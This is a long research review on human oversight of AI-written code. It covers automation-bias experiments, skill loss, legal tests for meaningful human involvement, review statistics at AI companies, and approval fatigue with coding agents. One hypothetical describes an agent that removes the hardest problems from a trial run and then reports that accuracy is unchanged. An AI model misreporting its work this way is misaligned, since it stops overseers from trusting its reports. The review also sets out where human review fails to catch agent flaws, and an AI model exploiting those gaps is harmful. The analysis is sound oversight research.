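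AI assistance can also stop people from acquiring the skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers learn Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once, while completing two short programming tasks. Half the developers, chosen at random, got a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code that used it, and finding errors in that code.

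Developers with the assistant scored 17% lower. They did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some spent a long time composing questions. Those who handed the whole task to the assistant finished in about 19.5 minutes and scored 39%, while those who had it write the code and then worked on understanding it took 24 minutes and scored 86%. This comparison is less reliable than the main result, because Shen and Tamkin sorted only 26 people into six styles after watching recordings of them, and the developers chose their own styles. Those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

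The quiz covered the skills people need to approve AI-written code. But the experiment lasted about an hour and involved a new library, so it measured learning and cannot show whether experienced engineers lose skill over years of supervising agents.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that it does, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and code faster than its supervisor can examine them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. The supervisor tires of these requests and starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because the agent does the work, the supervisor thinks through fewer problems and gradually loses familiarity with the code and the ability to judge it. Developers may then use the supervisor's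 careless approvals as feedback to train later agents, which would reinforce the behaviour that the supervisor failed to catch.

This position paper draws on research in aviation, medicine, essay writing and programming. The evidence that supervisors get tired and take poor shortcuts is fairly direct. The claim that supervising agents itself causes a lasting loss of skill is plausible, but it relies on studies of other kinds of automation and on users' self-reports.

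Mitchell and colleagues recommend better support for the people who supervise agents, not an end to supervision. They want developers to add deliberate pauses and displays that help a supervisor catch up on what is happening. They want employers to rotate supervisors, teach them to recognise fatigue, and give them work that keeps their skills alive. Rotation and practice take working time, which a company that adopted agents to save time may be reluctant to give up.

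### What reduces the bias

Several of the obvious remedies, some of which companies already use, do little in experiments. In Skitka's second study, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. The second person in each pair had to help monitor the instruments while doing multiplication problems, much like a reviewer with their own work to do. Pairs followed wrong instructions as often as individuals did, and adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference.

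Training helped only when it was specific. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions (64%), and telling students that they must verify everything produced no reliable improvement. Students who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, followed 2.59 (43%). That reduction is worthwhile but leaves many errors, and the specific training did not reduce omission errors at all. The results from the doctors in Pakistan, who had 20 hours of AI training, suggest that the problem persists after longer courses too.

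Making people accountable has a similarly mixed record. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots they would be accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. Putting an approver's name on a pull request resembles telling pilots they would be accountable, which didn't work.

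Another idea is for people to decide before they see the machine's answer, so that they have their own judgment to defend. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders in a trial with 70 doctors. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups did better than the 75% that doctors achieved with conventional resources. The doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

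That trial is not a fair test of whether deciding first protects against bad advice, because the AI was usually right and the researchers planted no errors. When advice is good, anything that makes people stick to their own opinions makes them less accurate. In the more informative study by Chanda and colleagues, every doctor recorded an answer before seeing the model's, yet they still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Recording an answer first lets a company measure how often its reviewers change their minds, but it doesn't keep them from giving up a correct answer when the advice is wrong.

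Planted errors have the best experimental support, at least against the low-prevalence effect. Airports already project fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage to train and monitor their screeners. Becker and colleagues tested whether this makes people better at finding real targets. Their participants searched for a letter T or O hidden among similar shapes, and in some sessions the researchers mixed in extra trials with a known target, followed by feedback. In an experiment that tracked eye movements, this raised detection of real targets from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant rise in false alarms. Planting targets seems to work by making targets feel more common, and the feedback was probably not the cause.

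However, when every planted target was a T, people got better at finding Ts but not Os. They looked first at shapes that resembled the targets they had been finding. If a company planted only crashes and arithmetic errors in its agents' changes, its reviewers would probably get better at spotting those, but a change that taught a model to ramble could pass as easily as before. The company also couldn't plant kinds of flaws that it hadn't thought of.

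Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried to eliminate the effect. The only one that helped was giving searchers bursts of trials with common targets and feedback, but this also increased false alarms. An AI company could tolerate more false alarms than a hospital, because delaying a sound change does less harm than recalling a healthy patient for a biopsy.

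### When the approver could not have done the task

The people in these experiments could do the task without the machine. Students with no aid caught 97% of the events that aided students often missed, and the dermatology doctors answered seven in ten questions correctly on their own. The experiments therefore measured how often people failed to use knowledge or evidence they already had, whereas someone approving a change that is beyond them has no correct answer of their own to start with.

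The findings apply most directly to changes that a reviewer could understand with enough time, such as the forty lines that divided each score by its length. If Bodkin and colleagues are right that the volume of AI work will overwhelm reviewers before its difficulty does, most approvals for now involve changes of this kind. Specific training and planted errors are worth trying for these reviews.

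Planted flaws would help much less with changes that are too difficult for reviewers to understand. They could still be used to measure how well reviewers tell flawed changes from sound ones, but reviewers would not learn to do this from them.

Accepting the machine's answer may not be a bias in that situation. If the students in the flight simulator had had no gauges or map, obeying every instruction would have been sensible, since the aid was right 94% of the time. They made errors because they didn't check the gauges and map, which were more reliable than the aid. Likewise, an approver who can't judge a change might reasonably accept it from an agent with a good record. The approval would then add no protection beyond the agent's own reliability.

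Such a record is also harder to establish than it was in the laboratory. The experimenters knew which of the aid's instructions were wrong because they had written them. A company can count an agent's errors only on changes that someone could check, which are likely to be the easier ones. A rate of 94% on changes that people can understand is therefore weak evidence of the agent's error rate on the ones they can't.

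## Legal tests for whether a human decision counts

Lawmakers have also had to deal with people who accept a machine's answer without checking it. If a law restricts only decisions in which no human takes part, a company can avoid the law by paying someone to click "confirm". Regulators and courts have therefore had to work out what a person must do for a decision to count as human.

The best-known restriction of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for someone or affect them about as seriously, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent,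 the person can demand that a human intervene and contest the result themselves.

### More than a token gesture

Under the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection regulators, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the machine's results and has no actual influence on them, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

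A reviewer's authority is easy to check, since a job description or an access setting will show it. Influence is harder to check because it shows only when the reviewer departs from the machine's answer. The regulators want companies to record how much humans are involved and at what stage. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), adds that participation must be active and more than symbolic.

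The guidelines do not require the reviewer to understand the algorithm. Their example of real involvement is a person who receives an automated recommendation and considers other factors before deciding. A loan officer can do this by looking at an applicant's payslips, without knowing how the computer calculated the score. The payslips have the same role as the gauges in the flight simulator.

### When the score is the decision

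A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough explanation of how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

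The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The German court handling the case had found that banks refused loans "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score was too low. The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise borrowers would lose their right to an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the bank generally could not, not knowing how SCHUFA had reached the score. The Court of Justice left the German court to determine whether German law contained a valid exception.

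The ruling rested on the factual finding that banks nearly always followed a low score (commentary on Verfassungsblog, 2023). It did not depend on what bank employees knew or how carefully they read an application. If banks had often overruled low scores, the result might have been different.

Like the definition of nominal approval, this test is based on what people do. But it measures how often they agree with the machine, and even good code reviewers approve nearly everything when flaws are rare, so by agreement alone they would look much like the banks. This strictness is reasonable for borrowers because they gain a right to an explanation when a decision counts as automated.

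### The UK's definition

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) dates the change to 5 February 2026.

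Failing the test now has milder consequences. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the new rules as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. An organisation can make more decisions automatically, but it must tell people about those decisions and let them object, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome.

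The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a 2026 report on recruitment, says the "critical question" is whether a person can really influence a decision before it applies and has the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter it. Discretion is a useful addition to the EU list because a recruiter may have the authority to change the software's ranking but no practical freedom to do so if their manager expects them to follow it. In its draft guidance, the ICO also expects reviewers to understand the basis of the machine's output, according to a summary by the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

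Many employers seem to fall short of this. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports the regulator's findings from 30 employers, gathered between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Inside Privacy, employers often called their tools "decision support" when no person was meaningfully involved. These employers therefore owed applicants safeguards that many had not put in place.

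The detailed rules are not settled. The ICO published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. It was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. In the EU, a proposal to amend the GDPR was still awaiting adoption on 1 July, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

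### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The GDPR and the UK Act sort decisions by whether a human took part. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. Article 14 requires more knowledge than the GDPR guidelines do, but it is knowledge of what the system does and where it fails, which the Patriot crews lacked.

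Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, though the experiments described earlier suggest that awareness alone will not achieve much. It has a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Pairs did no better than individuals in Skitka's study, but they worked together, so separate checks may work better.

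These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*.

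Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules of this type can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight those policies require. An agency can then adopt an unreliable algorithm and defend it by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, even though the oversight rule doesn't make the algorithm safer. The agency can also blame that official when the algorithm makes mistakes.

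Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both. The medical trials suggest that human checking is more often weak than useless. But it took trials to find that out, and none of the legal tests so far requires an organisation to measure how well its own reviewers perform.

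### Effective challenge in banks

US bank regulators have come closer to asking for such evidence. Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, price investments and estimate losses, and a faulty model can cost a bank a lot of money before anyone notices. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

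Reviewers need competence, incentives and influence. Competence means the technical skill to analyse the model and familiarity with the business that uses it. Incentives should reward finding problems, so reviewers should generally not have built the model, use it, or have a stake in whether it passes. Influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. The regulators suggested that a bank could demonstrate this influence with "a pattern of actual instances" in which reviewers' findings had led to changes in models or their use.

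That last suggestion is better than anything in the data protection tests, because reviewers who merely rubber-stamped changes could not produce such a record. The record is still incomplete evidence, because it does not show how many problems reviewers missed, and reviewers who want to look useful can always ask for small changes.

Under the guidance, reviewers were also to examine whether a model's design made sense, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. They were to vary its inputs, including to extreme values, to find where it became unreliable. They were to review material changes as well as new models, and to run an adjusted model alongside the original. An adjusted model that did not outperform the original probably needed more work before replacing it. The regulators warned against relying on a model's users to raise objections, since users rarely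 challenge results that favour them.

The regulators replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge, which now requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. The new text is more flexible about understanding. It accepts that evaluating a model's theory may matter for some models, while for others it may be more practical to measure how interpretable the model is or to compare it with other models. Bank regulators thus allow evidence about a model's behaviour in place of a full account of why it works.

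The revised guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves each bank to work out its own controls for such systems. The guidance sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces plans to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

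### One reward change under each test

None of these tests was written for training code, but we can try applying them to the engineer who approved dividing each answer's score by its length.

| Test | In the engineer's favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Could read the code and refuse the change | Saw no data on the length of wrong answers |
| SCHUFA judgment | Any record of refusing the agent's changes | A record of merging nearly everything it proposes |
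| UK test | Acted before the change took effect | Accepted the agent's reason without examining it |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Could reject the change or stop the run | Had no account of the agent's usual mistakes |
| Effective challenge (2011) | Did not write the change | Ran no tests of their own, and may have wanted the change merged |

The engineer would probably meet the authority requirement under every test, but competence is less clear. The engineer could read every line of the short change, which suggests competence to review it, but did not see that it would teach the model to ramble. A regulator who checked the engineer's qualifications and permissions would find nothing wrong.

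Only the bank guidance describes work that would probably have exposed the flaw. The new function takes an answer's length as an input, so a reviewer following the guidance would try short and long answers. Seeing the two penalties side by side, many engineers would ask why the training penalized long wrong answers less than short ones.

The comparison with the original would also have counted against the change. Accuracy was the same before and after the trial run, and under the 2011 guidance a new version that does no better than the old one is probably not ready to replace it. An AI company could not apply this standard to every change, because some are only meant to make training cheaper or the code tidier. But the agent's change was supposed to improve training, and nobody had shown that it did.

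This kind of review takes time. A bank may validate a model before first use and review it once a year, while an engineer at an AI company may have thirty pull requests waiting. The 2011 guidance matched the depth of review to the harm a model could do. An AI company could do the same by requiring independent tests for changes to reward signals and training data, and reviewing ordinary fixes less closely.

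### Which rules reach an AI company's own code

Almost none of this law applies to that engineer. Article 22 and its UK successor cover decisions about particular people, and changing a reward signal is not such a decision, even if the trained model later helps to choose who gets a loan. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, says that taking part in a system's training or programming does not count as human involvement in the decisions it later makes. A lender therefore could not cite the engineer's approval as evidence that a human made the loan decision.

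Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems in use, and the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The coding agent is in use inside the company, but writing software is not on the list of high-risk uses. However, the Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from developing the models. These companies can decide for themselves whether that requires a person to approve each change.

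California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The Act does not require a developer to promise that humans will approve every change to its training code, but a developer that made this promise in its framework would have to keep it.

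The US bank guidance applies only to banks. A reward model would otherwise fit the guidance's definition of a model quite well, since it uses statistical methods to turn data into numerical estimates. But the guidance also excludes generative AI, even when a bank uses a reward model to train its own language model.

None of these laws requires a person to approve AI-written changes to an AI system. The scientists' statement from Beijing calls for explicit human approval when AI systems improve themselves, but it is not binding. Each company can therefore decide who must approve a reward change, what approvers must know, and whether anyone checks how many bad changes they approve.

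## Code review when AI writes most of the code

AI companies have published more about how much code their models write than about what people must do before approving it. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. They also cite an interview in which OpenAI president Greg Brockman gave a figure of 80%. At Anthropic, Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May 2026 and over 90% in September, the latter according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October.

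Anthropic also sorts its research and development by how much of the work the AI does. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad request while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't require the human to understand the outputs. An engineer who only glanced at a summary would count as having approved them, just like one who read every line.

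Even this approval may soon cover less of the work. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, published a list of steps in AI adoption and placed the company on step 3, "pushing toward 4". On step 3, automated reviewers check the code and people deal only with exceptions. On step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them. Patriot's automatic mode gave its operators a similar role, since the system fired unless somebody stopped it.

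Some researchers have largely stopped reading code. Daniel Selsam has worked at OpenAI for almost five years and was an early developer of Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), Selsam warns that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take ownership of research that models drive. Selsam adds in a passage quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

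These are two people's impressions, and Selsam was writing to warn the public, so they don't establish how much code OpenAI's staff read. But they fit what an employee told Anthropic about days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

### The time it takes to read

As an illustration, suppose that in 2024 each engineer merged 100 lines of code a day, that one colleague read each change, and that people read 300 lines an hour. The average engineer would then have spent 20 minutes a day reading. Anthropic reported 8 times as much code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 and more than 45 times as much in the third, though the two figures may count code slightly differently.

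| Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | Lines to read each day | Time to read them all | Share read in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100 | 20 minutes | 100% |
| 8 times | 800 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 75% |
| 45 times | 4,500 | 15 hours | 13% |

An engineer could still manage the reading at 8 times the 2024 level by giving up other work. At 24 times, it would fill an eight-hour day, and at 45 times, even the most diligent engineer could not keep up.

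Lines of code overstate how much useful work people get done. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its newest model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and the company suspects even this was too high. Reviewers can also skim some code, such as automatically generated files. Even if they could safely skip two thirds of the lines, though, the rest would still take five hours a day at 45 times the 2024 level.

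A company with a more modest goal had the same problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. The additional pull requests were larger and more often contained features and bug fixes, so engineers had not reached the goal merely by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

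The load on each reviewer doubled, and within months of the announcement automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. He et al. compared developers before and after they adopted AI but did not assign the tools at random, so the size of the productivity gain is uncertain.

### What public pull requests record

GitHub records who reviewed each pull request and what they wrote, so researchers can measure review in public projects. Bodkin and colleagues examined merged pull requests from 224 organizations, of which 179 were AI developers and the rest were mostly larger organizations with some notable AI projects. The sample covers 2,135 repositories and between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The researchers compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

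By the end of that period, 17% of pull requests carried some trace of AI, such as a line that an agent adds to the record of a change. Some tools leave no trace by default, so the true share is higher, and the pull requests without a trace include some AI-written code. Comparing the two groups therefore understates any difference between human and AI work.

Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, about the same share as in 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did show a trace. In June 2026, the rates were 79% and 71%.

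The figures above count every pull request equally, so projects that merge many of them have the most influence. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weighted each project by its number of core contributors, the gap disappeared, and both June rates were 78%. Suppose two projects have ten core contributors each. One merges 900 AI-assisted pull requests and reviews 65% of them, while the other merges 100 and reviews 90%. The rate over all the pull requests is 67.5%, but the average of the two projects' rates is 77.5%. So the lower rate seems to come from projects that merge a lot of AI-assisted code for their size, and the typical contributor works on a project that reviews AI-assisted changes about as often as other changes.

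People review a much smaller share of changes from high-volume accounts than they used to. Bodkin and colleagues found 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of all merged pull requests rose from under 5% to 15%. In projects active throughout the study, however, people still reviewed 44% in June, so much of the decline came from other projects. The researchers selected these accounts by volume alone and did not establish how much AI they used.

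To gauge how carefully people reviewed code, Bodkin and colleagues also counted the comments that people attached to particular lines. In early 2024 reviewers wrote 3.96 of these per thousand changed lines. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for AI-assisted pull requests and 46% for the others. The first row of this table gives their figures, and the other two rows are calculated from their totals.

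| In pull requests that a person reviewed | Early 2024 | June 2026, AI-assisted | June 2026, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments per 1,000 changed lines | 3.96 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Average changed lines | 366 | 772 | 603 |
| Human comments per pull request | 1.45 | 1.11 | 1.10 |

Most of the fall in comments per line comes from pull requests getting longer. Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments per pull request, on changes that were about 65% to 110% longer. A few very large changes inflate the average lengths, even though the researchers capped the count at 20,000 lines per pull request. A reviewer who gave each pull request nearly as much attention as before would therefore seem much less attentive per line, and in a sense would be, because each line would get less attention.

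Reviewers may leave fewer comments for reasons other than understanding less. The code may contain fewer mistakes, or automated checks may have caught the small ones first. An engineer may also have questioned the agent at length before opening the pull request, and GitHub does not record that conversation. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive of reduced attention and would use it to decide where to look more closely. They add that a steady comment rate would not be evidence of good understanding either.

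### Whether reviewers are becoming less careful

Following the same reviewers over time removes some of these uncertainties. *Habituation at the Gate*, the study of 400 repeat reviewers described earlier, compared their first reviews of agents' code in 2025 with their latest. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers whose approval rates rose by more than ten percentage points also wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while those with roughly stable approval rates wrote as many comments as before.

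The study treats more approvals and fewer comments together as a sign of habit, on the grounds that a reviewer who had rationally come to trust an agent would still inspect its code as closely as before. That argument is weak, since better code also gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. The timing is better evidence of habit. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done, and the calendar date made almost no difference. If new versions of the agents explained the trend, approval should have risen with the date, whatever a reviewer's experience. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, found that the size of the changes did not explain the rise either.

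The follow-up also looked for signs of declining effort in the wording of comments. It concluded that no single measure of style would work for everyone, because reviewers mostly discuss different things, such as naming, tests or documentation. A company that wanted to spot tired reviewers from their comments would have to compare each reviewer's comments with that person's earlier ones.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), however, found that human review of agents' merged pull requests became more common. Over half of those merged in mid-2025 had received no human review, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the steady rate for human-written ones. People may have merged agents' work unchecked while it was a novelty and then begun to treat it like any other code. This trend and the one in the habituation study could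 both be real, because this paper measured whether anyone reviewed the code, while the habituation study measured what repeat reviewers did when they reviewed it.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as an author checking their own work. The developer seems closer to an author when the flaw is in the request itself. In the mathematics example, the engineer who asked for the change already believed that long answers had too much influence on training, and was unlikely to question that belief when the code came back.

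Approvals without any comment are especially hard to interpret because they don't show whether the reviewer examined the change. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined AI-written pull requests that drew no comments in popular Python projects. Many made the code substantially more complex, by adding more possible paths through it, and introduced problems that standard checking tools flag. Maintainers merged them anyway. They may have seen the problems and decided they didn't matter, or they may not have looked.

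A long discussion doesn't always indicate scrutiny. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared five agents and found that projects merged each agent's pull requests faster on average than human ones, although four of the five agents' pull requests drew more comments. Some of those comments may be instructions, such as a request to rename a function, which a reviewer can make without understanding what the function does. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues in which people who took part in reviews of agents' code were often steering the agent rather than judging its work independently.

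### Why plausible code is hard to judge

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code. When checking the code, 63% compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected the changed lines, and 53% concentrated on understanding the approach. Fewer relied on automated tests (38%) or another developer (21%).

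Of the respondents, 55% found it hard to review large changes or changes across several files, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked right. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Respondents were more likely to report this if they found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work, or if they felt more pressure to keep up with others. Nearly half worried about being held responsible for code they did not fully understand.

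These findings are based on developers' own accounts. The sample was not representative, and the researchers discarded nearly two thirds of the submissions, many because people had finished suspiciously fast. But developers have little reason to invent a habit of approving code they don't understand, so the true figure may well be higher than half.

Reviewers of human code rely on clues about the author. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 people from 31 countries how they judged human and AI pull requests. For human ones, 78% said the author's track record influenced their trust. An agent has no comparable history in the project, and its neat formatting and confident description are poor evidence of care because it produces them for good and bad code alike. For AI pull requests, respondents looked instead at the prompter's expertise and at whether the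 change was small.

They also claimed to apply a stricter standard to AI.

| What respondents said they do | Human pull requests | AI pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Approve mainly once they can reason through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Block a change if they cannot resolve a doubt in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

This is almost the opposite of what one would expect from people who rubber-stamp agents' work, and it is hard to reconcile with the finding that projects merge agents' pull requests faster than human ones. The respondents may be more careful than average, or they may have described how they would like to review. The pilots who shut down an engine over a false alarm also described a stricter standard than they had just applied.

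An experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, supports the less flattering explanation. The researchers asked 385 developers to accept or reject proposed code revisions, and varied the code's complexity and whether its label named a human or an AI as the author. The label made no statistically clear difference, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

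The developers in Singh's experiment let more errors through on harder code, which is worse for approval than general carelessness would be. A reviewer who can't follow a change could refuse it or ask for help, and approval would work best as a safeguard if reviewers did this more often as the code became harder. If the same happens at AI companies, sign-off gives the least protection on the changes where the approver most needs it. However, the experiment used single revisions, and the developers had no colleagues to ask and no product to protect.

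Code that works can also become impossible to change safely. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five people who build software with AI. One described some of the results as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". Another reported being unable to change parts of a system after losing track of why those parts were where they were. Each approval may have seemed reasonable at the time because the code worked, but the lack of understanding made later changes to the same system harder for the next person to judge.

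Some projects have responded with rules about who must take responsibility for the code. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, which found that 118 had policies on AI contributions. Most of those policies allowed AI assistance, and 74% required human involvement.

### Approving what an agent does

Developers who use coding agents also approve individual actions. During a task, an agent may stop to ask permission to run a command, open a file or connect to the internet. As Mitchell and colleagues warned, answering many such requests tires people, a problem known as *approval fatigue*.

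Wu and colleagues asked respondents about seven kinds of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind without looking at it closely. The share was highest for connecting to the internet or outside services (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%). Approving a familiar, harmless command without close review can be sensible, but it is harder to defend when the command reads a file of passwords.

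Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. However, developers who inspected the changed lines tended to be more careful about certain actions, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a list of changed lines gives people something concrete to check, whereas with a permission request they have to predict what a command will do.

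Knowing about the risks did not make developers more careful either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they heard about and how many requests they approved. People working on systems where a failure could cause physical harm also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action less carefully.

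Experienced users may be supervising agents by interrupting them rather than approving each action. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's usage records, in which experienced users of Claude Code more often let it act without asking but also interrupted it more often. This could be a better use of attention than answering every permission request. However, developers who interrupted agents mostly did so because the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach. Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command as a reason. By the time someone notices such a command in the output, it may already have run.

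Whether approvals protect anyone depends, as with code, on what share of the harmful requests people refuse. Wu's survey measured habits, and even a precise acceptance rate would not show that share.

When an agent writes training code, its actions can matter as much as the code it submits. Suppose the agent in the mathematics example had removed the hardest problems from the trial run because they kept crashing it, and reported that accuracy had not changed. The forty lines in the pull request would be the same, so a reviewer could not learn from them that the evidence for the change was worthless. Only 20% of Wu's respondents said they kept or checked a log of what their agents did.

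### Whether tests and monitoring can carry the load

One reply to all this is that human review was often shallow before AI arrived. Nearly a quarter of the pull requests in Bodkin and colleagues' sample for early 2024 had no human review within eight weeks. A 2013 study they cite found that reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change in front of them. Anthropic's engineers also missed bugs that later caused incidents on claude.ai, and the company estimates that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them. But the old reviews were not worthless, because other research links participation in review to fewer defects after release.

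The lighter review of agents' code has also done little visible damage so far. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five agents with human ones in popular projects. The agents' code showed warning signs of security problems no more often than human code, and it needed no more follow-up work per line. Differences between agents were much larger than the difference between agents and people. Compared with human changes, the odds that a project later undid a merged change were half as high for the best agent and about 30% higher for the worst. Reviewers therefore have good reason to consider which agent wrote a change.

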